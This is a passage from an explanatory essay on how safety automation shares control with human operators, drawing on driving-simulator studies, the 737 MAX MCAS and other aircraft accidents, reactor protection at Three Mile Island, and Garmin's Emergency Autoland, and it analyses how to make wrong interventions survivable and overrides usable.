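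| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

Drivers with the minimal-deviation filter had almost no failures. The filter intervened for 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305, with each control on a scale from −1 to 1). If those averages cover only the moments when a filter was acting, as the wording suggests, the two filters changed the drivers' commands by nearly the same total amount. The minimal-deviation filter spread the changes over more time, and drivers felt more in control with it.

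This is good evidence that the form of a correction affects how people feel about it, separately from how well it protects them. It is weaker evidence for another of the researchers' conclusions, that the minimal-deviation filter doesn't reduce agency at all. The unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control, and with fewer than 30 people in each group, a modest loss of agency could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

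The comparison may also have been unfair to the last-resort filter, which might have scored better with a smoother fallback. Its fallback commands came from a network that had never been rewarded for driving smoothly, and the filter applied them in full, while the other filter usually applied only part of them.

The winning filter didn't follow its rule exactly either. Searching all possible commands for the one closest to the driver's gave unsatisfactory safety because of errors in the learned margin. The researchers instead had the filter consider 2,000 commands on a straight line between the driver's command and the fallback, and choose the one closest to the driver's that met the rule. As a result, a driver who only needed to ease off the throttle might also get some of the fallback's steering.

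They chose *γ* = 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. In tests with a software driver, higher values made the ride smoother but the corrections larger. At the simulator's 30 steps a second, a value of 0.7 lets the margin halve in about 0.07 seconds, compared with about 0.7 seconds in the braking example. The filter that drivers liked was therefore much closer to a last-resort filter than the one in that example.

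The safety result has no formal guarantee, because the proof that a solution always exists assumes a correct margin and the network only approximates one. The filter also couldn't guarantee against collisions, because the training treated the other car as part of the surroundings and not as an opponent that might swerve on purpose. The simulator didn't move, so participants felt no jolts, and after a crash they only had to restart. Abrupt braking in a real car might bother people more, but they might also forgive it more readily if it had just saved their lives.

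Ten minutes is also too short to show how drivers behave once they are used to the help. In the final session, which had no assistance, both filter groups were slower than they had been with the filter, and slightly slower than the drivers who had never had one. The differences weren't significant, but they are consistent with the concern that a filter that unobtrusively corrects mistakes gives drivers less reason to learn from them.

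### Real cars and robot arms

The Toyota Research Institute, some of whose staff also took part in the racing study, has tested a minimal-deviation filter with the motion that the simulator lacked. In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) put the filter on a full-size car that a human driver was drifting around a closed course. Drifting means deliberately sliding the car sideways through a bend, where ordinary stability control would step in. The filter allowed the slide but acted when the car came close to spinning. It calculated each correction in less than 50 millionths of a second on average, so the method doesn't need a powerful computer.

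The smallest sufficient correction can still be large. At times, the filter changed the steering by 5.5 radians at the wheel, most of a full turn, and it cut the driving torque by as much as 407 newton metres. In one two-second stretch, the car stayed under control, while a simulation using the driver's own commands ended in a spin. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) reports a similar comparison on a full-size electric car, in which shared control avoided an obstacle more smoothly than the driver's inputs alone. Both comparisons assume that the driver would have done the same without the filter, but a driver who felt the car begin to spin would probably have reacted.

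Dallas and colleagues didn't ask drivers what they thought of the filter, and they left the problem of errors in the car's mathematical model to future work. Those errors matter more for an ordinary driver, whose tyres wear and whose roads ice over.

In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) asked for feedback from ten people who used virtual reality to steer a simulated robot arm through clutter and pick up cubes. In some trials, the software averaged their commands with its own. Averaging can turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. For example, if the person steers left around a post and the software steers right, the average goes straight into it. The filter therefore checked the combined command.

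Participants were split between those who preferred no help and those who preferred the automatic guidance with the filter. The combined ratings showed no significant differences among the six versions, which is unsurprising with ten people. In separate automatic runs, the arm spent less time touching obstacles with the filter than with a softer method that only discouraged it from getting close. Brief contacts remained because the filter worked in steps and with approximations, and the arm's joints moved more jerkily than with the softer method. A minimal-deviation rule is smoother than a sudden takeover, but not necessarily smoother than every alternative.

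### Limiting the machine's command instead

All these filters check the human's command. Partly in response to the 737 MAX crashes, Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, designed a filter that checks the automation's command instead. The aircraft receives the sum of the pilot's command and the automation's, and the filter changes only the automation's part, by the smallest amount that keeps the pilot's workload within limits. Setting the automation's command to zero always meets this requirement, so the filter can never be forced to keep the automation engaged.

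It is hard to define a normal workload. If faulty automation pushes the aircraft off course, the pilot works harder, and a system that learns its limits from the flight in progress may start to treat that effort as normal. Uzun and Yildiz avoid this by taking the limits from a model of how the same pilot would fly without assistance. In simulations of an F-16 holding its pitch, the limits did not change under four severe kinds of faulty assistance.

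No human pilots took part, and the guarantee assumes a well-trained pilot who can keep the aircraft stable alone. The 737 MAX crews fitted that description at the start of their flights, but the trainee who blacked out over Arizona could not fly his aircraft. A filter always free to disengage the automation could have switched off the only system controlling it.

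## Making a wrong intervention survivable

A system that can take control will eventually do so without good reason, so its designer has to make sure that people can survive the mistake. On the 737 MAX, one false sensor reading could start an intervention, and the rest of the design allowed it to grow until the pilots could no longer counter it.

### What MCAS was for

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to handle like its predecessor but gave it larger engines, mounted higher and farther forward. In tight turns and close to a stall, these engines made the control column lighter to pull than US rules allow. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with speed. The pilot then had to pull harder to keep the nose up. Once the angle of attack had fallen, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. MCAS worked only in manual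 flight with the flaps retracted.

Airliners don't normally fly in those conditions. The FAA later tested the aircraft with MCAS completely failed and confirmed that pilots could continue flying and land safely. An unneeded intervention, which could destroy the aircraft, was therefore far more dangerous than a missed one.

### How the pilots' corrections restarted it

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that sensor kept reading falsely high, the following happened:

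1. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed it could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
2. The pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which interrupted MCAS and moved the stabilizer back.
3. The pilot released the switch, and the release reset MCAS.
4. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer by another full increment, starting from wherever it now was.

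With a sensor stuck high, the intervention could continue indefinitely instead of ending when the nose came down, as it would have with a working sensor. Even a brief press of the switch was enough to restart it.

Suppose each command moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot trimmed back 1.5 degrees before letting go. After four rounds, which would take little more than a minute, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees out of position. To hold the nose up, the pilot has to pull the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabilizer. The elevator has limited travel, and the further the stabilizer is out of position, the more of that travel the pilot uses just to fly level, until none is left.

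When a 737's trim motor wrongly drives the nose down, a pilot's natural reaction is to pull back on the control column. This trips a cutout switch that stops the motor in most other trim runaways. MCAS bypassed that switch because it was meant to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling, so pulling back didn't stop it.

The pilots could still disable MCAS with two switches on the centre console, which cut power to the trim motor, and then move the stabilizer with a hand wheel. One Lion Air crew did this and reached their destination. On the aircraft's next flight, Lion Air 610, a different crew faced false readings, and all 189 people on board died. Despite this evidence, the FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could handle it.

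On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised emergency procedure. Four months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. Its crew did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power, and after two brief trim inputs MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Comparing the sensors

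The corrected software reads both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose that figure to allow for the sensors' normal tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage, so a smaller sensor error can still affect MCAS.

When the two readings roughly agree, the software uses the median of the two readings and the value it used last time. If it last used 4 degrees and the sensors now read 3 and 8, it uses 4 again. This reduces the effect of a reading that jumps up and down.

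The general rule is to compare independent sensors before acting, but the FAA allowed MCAS to continue with one sensor if the other's circuit fails in a way the electronics can detect. The FAA accepted this because it considered a further sensor failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then make only one command.

Comparing the two sensors can't reveal an error they share, so maintenance matters too. On Lion Air 610, the faulty sensor was a replacement that someone had miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The revised repair manual requires an independent final check, and airlines had to test both sensors on every 737 MAX before flying it again.

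### Limiting what one fault can do

MCAS can now act only once each time the measured angle of attack rises past the threshold, and the angle has to fall well below the threshold before another rise counts. The rise has to happen after the flaps are up, so a sensor stuck high since take-off should never trigger MCAS. If the pilot trims, MCAS pauses, and afterwards it can complete only what remains of its original command. More generally, automation should need new evidence before it repeats an intervention, and an operator's attempt to correct it doesn't count as evidence.

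A sensor that swung between low and high could still trigger one command after another, so the software limits the total too. It compares the stabilizer's current position with its position when MCAS first acted. If the difference reaches a set limit, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. The limit leaves the pilots enough elevator to fly level using the column alone, without touching the trim or cutout switches. A similar limit would suit any system that adds to an operator's input:

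machine's largest total correction ≤ operator's largest correction − what the operator needs for manoeuvring

The original MCAS limited each command but not their total, much as Citigroup limited each stock but not the whole basket. The corrected MCAS limits the total, which ensures that pilots can hold the nose up by pulling the column. Pulling still doesn't stop MCAS, because MCAS bypasses the column's cutout switch. Given the other changes, the FAA doesn't expect MCAS ever to reach the new limit.

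### Checking the computers and informing the crew

While reviewing the trim system, Boeing and the FAA found another fault that could drive the stabilizer the wrong way. It would occur only after an extremely unlikely failure inside a flight control computer, but if that happened, the crew would have had to react in time.

The 737 MAX has two flight control computers, and each now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation. If they differ for a total of one second, the computer that detects the difference takes over and blocks the other's commands. At MCAS's rate, the stabilizer would move only about a quarter of a degree in that time.

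Both computers use the same sensor data for this check, so it can catch a faulty computer but not a faulty sensor. Automatic checks can also raise false alarms. During Boeing's test flights, a warning light came on because the two computers had received slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software.

Pilots also need to know when the sensors disagree. Boeing had intended the AOA DISAGREE alert to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. It now works on every 737 MAX and appears when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The original MCAS could complete a full command in under 10 seconds, so the alert alone would not have been enough protection. It is more useful for helping the crew interpret other symptoms, such as conflicting airspeed readings. A separate light comes on when the software switches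 MCAS off, and it requires no action from the crew.

The FAA tightened its requirement on pilot response during the review. An August draft (FAA, 2020) asked that pilots have the means to recognise and respond to unwanted stabilizer movement, which Boeing could have achieved with better procedures and training. By November, the FAA was asking that safe flight not depend on how quickly pilots respond, which meant changing the aircraft.

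Boeing also tested the new design in a simulator with four airline crews, each of which faced at least four of seven failure scenarios. A test with four crews can reveal a confusing procedure, but it is too small to show how slowly some pilots might react. That is a good reason to choose a design that depends little on reaction time.

### Three sensors on Qantas Flight 72

Adding sensors doesn't guarantee that the software will use them well. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when its flight control computers abruptly pushed the nose down. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but it had no effect for about two seconds.

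According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. The nose dropped again, less steeply, within three minutes, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

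The A330 had three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to its own data unit. One unit had begun to mix up its data, probably by attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another. Most of its angle-of-attack readings were still correct, but it also sent brief spikes of 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2 degrees.

With three readings, a simple defence is to use the middle one, and the A330's computers did this for most measurements. Airbus had a reason to treat angle of attack differently. Sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage, so if the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong by a similar amount and outvote sensor 1 on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

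- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle of the three readings, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If any sensor differed too much for more than one second, they rejected its data unit for the rest of the flight.
- After the 1.2 seconds, they took a new average of sensors 1 and 2 without first comparing it with sensor 3.

A spike that lasted less than a second could therefore start the 1.2-second hold without getting the data unit rejected. If another spike was present when the hold ended, the computers accepted it as real. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation using these values:

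| Time since the first spike began | Reading from sensor 1 | Reading from sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

Another safeguard prolonged the error. The software normally limited how fast the angle value could change, so that a false jump would have little effect. That limit didn't apply to the first value after the hold, but it did apply to later ones, so the false angle took time to fade after the spike had gone. As a result, the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds.

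Airbus had introduced the flaw in the early 1990s, when it redesigned the software to fix a problem found in flight tests. In its safety assessment, Airbus recognised that a falsely high angle could pitch the aircraft down, but did not identify this way of producing one. The maker of the data unit had not identified such spikes as a possible failure either. The ATSB advised designers to examine how safety-critical software handles different input values in each mode, especially when it changes modes. The flaw in MCAS also appeared during such a change, when the pilot released the trim switch.

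### Why Flight 72 survived

Flight 72 descended 690 feet before it began climbing back to its cruising height. The captain's quick reaction helped, and so did the limits Airbus had placed on the software. The stall protection had added 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a function that counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed had added 6. The total of 10 degrees was close to the most the two functions could command.

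The two functions were more limited near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection would act only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would reject a faulty data unit after one second. The other function worked only at high speed, with the flaps and landing gear retracted. When Airbus simulated a false pitch-down just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

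A wrong correction is also easier to survive if it ends by itself than if the operator has to undo it. The elevator returned to the captain's control once the false angle had faded, whereas the 737's stabilizer stayed where MCAS had left it.

The A330 would have switched off its stall protection if the angle of attack had exceeded 30 degrees. The false value was 26 degrees, so an error large enough to pass that limit would have caused a gentler pitch-down.

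Backup computers offer little protection against a design mistake that they all share. After the first pitch-down, the system detected inconsistencies and put another computer in charge, but that computer ran the same algorithm on the same false data, so cross-checking between computers did not prevent a second pitch-down. The system dropped the stall protection only during the second pitch-down, when enough faults had accumulated.

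The crew could have prevented both pitch-downs by switching off the faulty unit's air data. They received a stream of warnings, most of them false, but nothing on their displays suggested doing this in time. Airbus issued a procedure for it about a week after the accident. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds. That would have been soon enough on Flight 72, where the first pitch-down came two minutes after the fault began, but two badly timed spikes could have caused one sooner.

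Airbus therefore changed the software as well. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the new version has no 1.2-second hold and makes further comparisons among the three sensors. If a data unit's readings oscillate, the software also rejects that unit for the rest of the flight.

The ATSB knew of no other false pitch-down of this kind in 28 million flight hours. It found that this rate of one in 28 million hours met the certification standard for such a severe event, which allows at most one in 10 million. With only one event, however, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one in a billion hours to one in 5 million, so the true rate could have been twice the permitted maximum.

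### Switching off when the sensors disagree

The corrected 737 MAX switches MCAS off when its sensors disagree. Switching a system off prevents useful interventions as well as wrong ones, so the designer has to compare the risk of leaving it on with the risk of turning it off.

Suppose a fault has just appeared. Let *w* be the chance that the system, if left on, will intervene wrongly before landing, and let *p* now be the chance that the danger it guards against arises in that time. As before, *F* is the cost of an unneeded intervention, *M* the cost of the harm and *h* the chance that the human recovers unaided. Even if the system would always prevent the harm when left on, it should switch off if

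*wF* > *p*(1 − *h*)*M*

The choice is easy for MCAS. When two sensors disagree, the software can't tell which is wrong, so *w* is high. Pilots can also fly safely without MCAS.

Auto GCAS is a harder case, because a pilot who has blacked out will die without it. But a false recovery could also destroy the aircraft, so *F* and *M* might be equal. If *w* is 1% and the chance of a blackout in a dive is one in 10,000, leaving the system on is 100 times as risky as switching it off. This supports the decision to put "do no harm" first, although a pilot may need the system after it has switched itself off.

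The comparison can be wrong if the designer takes *p* and *h* from ordinary flights, because faults and dangers often have the same cause. Air France Flight 447 lost its stall protection because ice interrupted its airspeed readings, and the same ice made the pilots unusually likely to stall. On that flight, *p* was much higher than normal and *h* was much lower.

A third sensor can let a system stay on safely, because the software can reject the one reading that disagrees and continue with the other two, as the corrected A330 does. But if two faulty sensors agree, the software can reject the good one. Airbus considered this possibility when it developed the A330 and judged it extremely improbable.

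Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. Water had frozen inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors and jammed them at similar angles. When the crew deliberately slowed down to check the stall protection, it didn't work and the aircraft stalled.

The designer also has to decide how long the system should stay off. Leaving it off for the rest of the flight may remove protection because of a brief fault, but restarting it requires some evidence that the fault has gone. The original MCAS started again after five seconds, and the A330 went back to using the faulty data unit after 1.2 seconds, both without adequate evidence.

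Limiting control authority makes this choice easier because it lowers *F*, so a system can stay on with less certain data. The corrected MCAS can continue with one sensor after a recognised failure partly because a wrong command would now do little harm. Auto GCAS can't limit its authority in the same way, because a weaker pull-up would have to start earlier than pilots would accept.

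## Designing the operator's override and the return of control

A system can switch itself off only for faults it was designed to detect. For any other fault, the operator has to overrule it. The designer has to decide whether operators can do this, what action they take, how long the override lasts, and what condition the vehicle or process is in when they regain control.

| Operator's action | How long the operator override lasts | Example |
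|---|---|---|
| None available | Not applicable | An A320's stall protection in normal law |
| Push harder | As long as the operator keeps pushing | A 777's bank limit |
| Use a switch | Until someone switches the system on again | A 737's trim cutout switches |

A temporary override is useful when a system works properly but doesn't fit the situation, as when a driver pushes the accelerator past a speed limiter's resistance to finish overtaking. If the system is faulty, the operator needs a way to switch it off, because pushing against it for the rest of the journey is tiring and may not work. An off switch alone isn't enough, because someone who uses it for one awkward moment may forget to switch the system back on.

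### Pushing against the autopilot

On the night of 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was flying by hand on the approach to Nagoya in Japan. At about 1,000 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which starts an automatic climb away from the runway. Thrust increased and the aircraft drifted above its approach path. The captain told the first officer to correct it. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a page of lessons from the accident, the first officer then engaged the autopilot, still in go-around mode, while pushing the control column forward to descend.

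The control column moved the elevator to push the nose down. The autopilot moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose up and climb. The stabilizer has about three times the elevator's area, and it moved from 5.3 degrees to its limit of about 12.3. The first officer tried the electric trim switch, which doesn't work while the autopilot is on. The two surfaces opposed each other for about 30 seconds.

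The autopilot disengaged at about 700 feet, but the stabilizer stayed at its limit. Automatic low-speed protection then added thrust, which raised the nose further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over, couldn't hold the nose down even with the column fully forward, and tried to climb away. The nose rose to about 53 degrees and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

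In most modes, though not in landing or go-around, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the column would have disconnected the autopilot. In those two modes the pilot could overrule the autopilot's elevator commands, but the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer, the more powerful surface, however hard the pilot pushed. Airbus's manual presented this arrangement as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot, but also warned that it could leave the aircraft dangerously out of trim.

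The crew had little chance of noticing the stabilizer move. The trim wheels and position indicators were on the centre console, out of view of a pilot looking ahead and hard to read in the dark. The sound that signalled this movement played only when a pilot was using the trim switches.

Crews had already got into similar trouble in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In 1991, near Moscow, an Airbus A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees, and it climbed steeply and stalled four times before the crew recovered. In June 1993 Airbus offered new software that would disconnect the autopilot after a 15-kilogram push in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus labelled the change "recommended", and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair. The new software would probably have prevented the crash, since the first officer was pushing hard in go-around mode, well above 400 feet. Regulators made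 the change compulsory later in 1994.

Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) lists twelve causal factors, including poor coordination between the pilots and the captain's delay in taking over. But it argues that training has limits, because people under severe stress think less well and have little time. It recommends that pilots be able to regain control at any height by pushing hard enough on the control column, and that Airbus consider a way to stop the elevator and horizontal stabilizer from working against each other for long.

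An autopilot that disconnects too easily is also dangerous. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a landing-gear light when someone probably nudged the control column and switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed, and the aircraft descended into the Florida Everglades, killing about 100 people. An accidental disconnection is worst near the ground, which may be why Airbus had excluded the landing and go-around modes. A high force threshold and an unmistakable warning are a better safeguard than an autopilot that keeps opposing the pilot's inputs.

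### A function the crew had never heard of

On 27 December 1991, Scandinavian Airlines Flight 751, an MD-81, took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off and damaged both of the aircraft's rear-mounted engines. About 25 seconds into the flight, the right engine began to surge: the airflow inside it repeatedly reversed with a bang. Pilots usually respond to a surge by reducing thrust.

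The captain pulled the right throttle back, but the surging continued. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81* describes how Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR) was counteracting the captain's input. Some airlines cut thrust sharply after take-off to reduce noise, and if an engine then fails, the aircraft may start to descend. To prevent this, ATR compares the engines and advances the throttles if they differ enough. One clutch drives both throttles, so ATR also increases thrust on the failed engine. The designers had assumed this was harmless and had not considered a surging engine.

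ATR switched on about a second after the first surge. It had moved the lever forward by about 7% of its travel by the time the captain pulled it back by about 10%, so the net reduction was only 3%. When the captain let go, the lever began to move slowly forward again. The left engine started surging too. Both engines failed within two seconds of each other, 78 seconds into the flight, and the crew crash-landed in a field. All 129 people on board survived.

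A larger reduction might not have saved the engines, because the ice had already damaged them. Still, the accident is a clear case of an available override that was of no use. Either pilot could have disconnected the automatic throttle with a switch on the levers, but they had no reason to, because neither they nor their airline knew about ATR. The manufacturer's manuals described it under a noise-reduction procedure that SAS didn't use. In the cockpit, the only signs were a change of mode on a small display, a different lit button and the slow movement of the levers.

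The FAA later ordered a new procedure for a surging engine, which begins with disconnecting the automatic throttle. This helps crews who remember the procedure, but a throttle that stopped advancing when the pilot pulled it back would also have helped a crew who had never heard of ATR.

Two design rules find support in both accidents and in MCAS, which bypassed the cutout that pulling on the column would normally trip. An operator's natural response to an unwanted intervention should disengage the machine. Operators must also know that the function exists and be able to see when it is acting. Accident reports are a biased sample, though, because they contain many cases in which the operator needed to overrule the machine, while a crew saved by a machine that overrode them may never appear in one.

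### Why reactors finish what they start

In nuclear power plants, by contrast, IEEE 603, a standard for safety systems, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun. Operators must then take a deliberate step to return the system to normal. The US nuclear regulator planned to apply the standard's 1991 edition to all protection-system changes begun in operating plants from 1 January 1998 (NRC, 1997). However, the rule it adopted in 1999 let existing plants keep to an older standard, IEEE 279. Safety assessments also avoid relying on quick action by operators. In Britain, they have traditionally assumed that operators take no action in the first 30 minutes.

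On 28 March 1979, the second of two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania shut down automatically after its supply of feedwater failed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. About two minutes into the accident, pumps automatically began to inject emergency cooling water.

Water was still escaping through the valve, but the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the coolant, was rising. The operators wrongly concluded that the reactor had too much water. They had been trained to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, and within a few minutes they shut off one injection pump and sharply reduced the flow from another. About half the core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left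 the emergency cooling on.

The first officer at Nagoya was right about which way to pitch the aircraft, but the operators' natural response at Three Mile Island was wrong, and the core overheated because they could override the system.

The earlier formula for choosing between a soft and a hard limit also applies here, with forced completion as the hard limit. If operators judge well, stopping 90% of unneeded activations and only 10% of needed ones, but an accident costs 10,000 times as much as an unneeded activation, forced completion is better when more than about one activation in 1,100 is needed. Very few machines that take control from their operators have a cost ratio that high.

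The drawback is that operators have to let the system act on false alarms. An unneeded injection puts cold water into hot metal pipes and takes the plant out of service. If it continues long enough, it can fill the pressurizer and force water through the relief valves, which can then stick open. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to prevent something close to this, so "completion" can't mean that the pumps must run forever.

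The solution was to let operators stop the pumps based on measurements instead of their general impression of the plant. The NRC sent nine bulletins to operating plants between April and July 1979. The new instructions for reactors like the one at Three Mile Island were to keep injecting until the coolant was well below its boiling point. The NRC also had plants revise their procedures for small leaks, as its *Task I.C* describes.

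Operators still need to be able to start a protective action themselves. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, the automatic shutdown at the Salem plant's first reactor failed twice in February 1983, because poor maintenance had left relays too worn to open the breakers. Both times, the operators shut the reactor down by hand. It is therefore sensible to make a reactor's protection easy to start and hard to stop. This arrangement suits machines that have a safe state to go to, but an aircraft doesn't have one until it has landed.

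### Drivers who hold the wheel still

Steering can avoid some collisions that braking can't. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, or accelerate sideways at 6. It needs 25 metres to stop. Moving 2 metres sideways takes √(2 × 2 / 6), or about 0.8 seconds, and the car travels 16 metres forward in that time. At 30 metres per second, the distances are 56 metres for braking and 24 for steering. These figures ignore the time the brakes and tyres take to respond.

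Earlier research cited in *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues, 2014) found that most drivers brake even when swerving would work better. Automatic steering could help, but in studies for interactIVe, a European research project, drivers who were still connected to the steering tended to hold the wheel and disturb the automatic manoeuvre. In the example above, if the driver's grip halves the sideways acceleration, the car moves only 1 metre in 0.8 seconds and hits the obstacle.

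This reflex can defeat a system that only adds force to the steering wheel. A report from a Swedish project on heavy vehicles, published by the innovation agency Vinnova, attributes about 32% of deaths and severe injuries in crashes involving heavy vehicles to collisions with oncoming cars or trucks. It also concludes that, for a quick swerve to avoid such a collision, the system has to counter the driver's reflex as well as add force to the steering wheel.

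One solution is to decouple the steering wheel briefly, so that the driver's hands don't affect the tyres. Software can do this in steer-by-wire cars, where the link between the wheel and the tyres is electronic. *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, by Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, summarises two simulator studies and one test-track study of different designs for automatic steering, carried out at the German Aerospace Center. Heesen and colleagues compared decoupled drivers with drivers who stayed connected. Decoupling helped the car avoid the obstacle, but it made drivers less able to correct a manoeuvre that the car should never have started, such as a swerve into oncoming traffic.

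How bad that would be depends heavily on how long the wheel stays decoupled. If the car accelerates sideways at *a* for *t* seconds, and the driver then immediately steers back just as hard, the car has moved sideways by

*a* × *t*²

before it is travelling straight again. At 6 metres per second squared, half a second of decoupling moves the car 1.5 metres. One second moves it 6 metres, which is further than the width of a traffic lane. And no driver responds immediately.

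Half a second isn't long enough for the 2-metre swerve in the example, so a fixed time limit alone would make the system less useful. The car could instead reconnect the wheel when the driver seems to be deliberately steering against the turn. But a reflex grip and a deliberate correction both begin with a similar force against the turn, and the software has only a few tenths of a second to distinguish them.

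Researchers at the Universität der Bundeswehr München, including Markus Sieber, have tested emergency steering with distracted drivers and with an occupied oncoming lane. Decoupling the steering wheel makes more sense when the driver is distracted and probably has less to contribute, but an occupied lane makes a wrong swerve much more dangerous. A cautious designer would therefore decouple the wheel only if the sensors showed that the neighbouring lane was empty, and would accept that the system couldn't help on many narrow roads.

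Decoupling also complicates the return of control. During the manoeuvre, the steering wheel may be straight while the tyres are turned. If the car reconnects them suddenly, either the steering wheel jerks in the driver's hands or the car changes direction. The software therefore has to realign them first, while the car is still moving fast and the driver is trying to understand what happened. *Transition of Control*, by Willemsen, Stuiver and Hogema, treats returning control to the driver as a separate design problem, and includes systems that make automatic evasive manoeuvres among those that raise it.

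### Emergency Autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland can take over a light aircraft, choose an airport, land and stop on the runway. It exists mainly for aircraft with a single pilot who becomes incapacitated. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* gives three ways for it to start:

- A pilot or passenger presses a button.
- The system detects erratic flying, levels the aircraft and gets no response from the pilot.
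- The cabin loses pressure, the aircraft descends automatically and the system gets no response from the pilot.

The second system works in stages. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, it first nudges the controls when the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. If the pilot resists the nudges for a while, it switches on the autopilot to level the wings. If the pilot leaves the autopilot on for long enough, Autoland takes over.

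This seems to break the rule from Nagoya, because pushing against the automation makes it take more control. Garmin's design works this way because a pilot who has lost all sense of which way is up, for example inside a cloud, may push just as hard as one who is right. A natural corrective action is good evidence of what operators want only if they know which way up they are, so the design treats continued pushing as a possible symptom of disorientation. Pilots who want control can show it with a separate, simple action at any time, by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot button on the panel.

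According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), when Autoland activates automatically, it waits two minutes before taking control so that a pilot can cancel it. When someone activates it by pressing the button, it waits at most 10 seconds. A passenger could cancel Autoland by mistake, so the screen then shows how to restart it.

On 20 December 2025, Autoland completed its first landing in a real emergency. A King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop carrying two pilots and no passengers, suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the plane safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

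Both pilots were conscious. In King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, Garmin confirmed that this was the system's first complete use in an actual emergency. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said in the same article that the pilots put on oxygen masks immediately and chose to leave the system on because of cloud, mountains, ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" nature. It said they were ready to take over if anything went wrong. This account comes from the pilots' employer, which had an interest in defending their reasoning. The FAA began an investigation, according to Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*.

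Autoland checks for a response, but it can't distinguish a pilot who is unable to respond from one who decides not to. It reported by radio only that the pilot was unable to respond, so everyone listening, including controllers, had reason to believe that nobody could fly the aircraft. The pilots also had trouble correcting this. The Air Current reports that a nearby pilot recorded one of them saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. To change frequency, they would have had to cancel Autoland.

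Garmin designed Autoland to work with nobody capable at the controls, and according to The Air Current the regulators certified it on that assumption. They accepted lower reliability than for the automatic landing systems on airliners, because a passenger who can't fly has little chance of landing safely. In that case *h*, the chance that the human recovers unaided, is close to zero, so even an imperfect system is a large improvement. With two trained pilots breathing oxygen, *h* may have been higher than the system's chance of success. Leaving Autoland on could still have been reasonable, because the pilots could monitor it and take over, and they might have passed out if their oxygen had failed.

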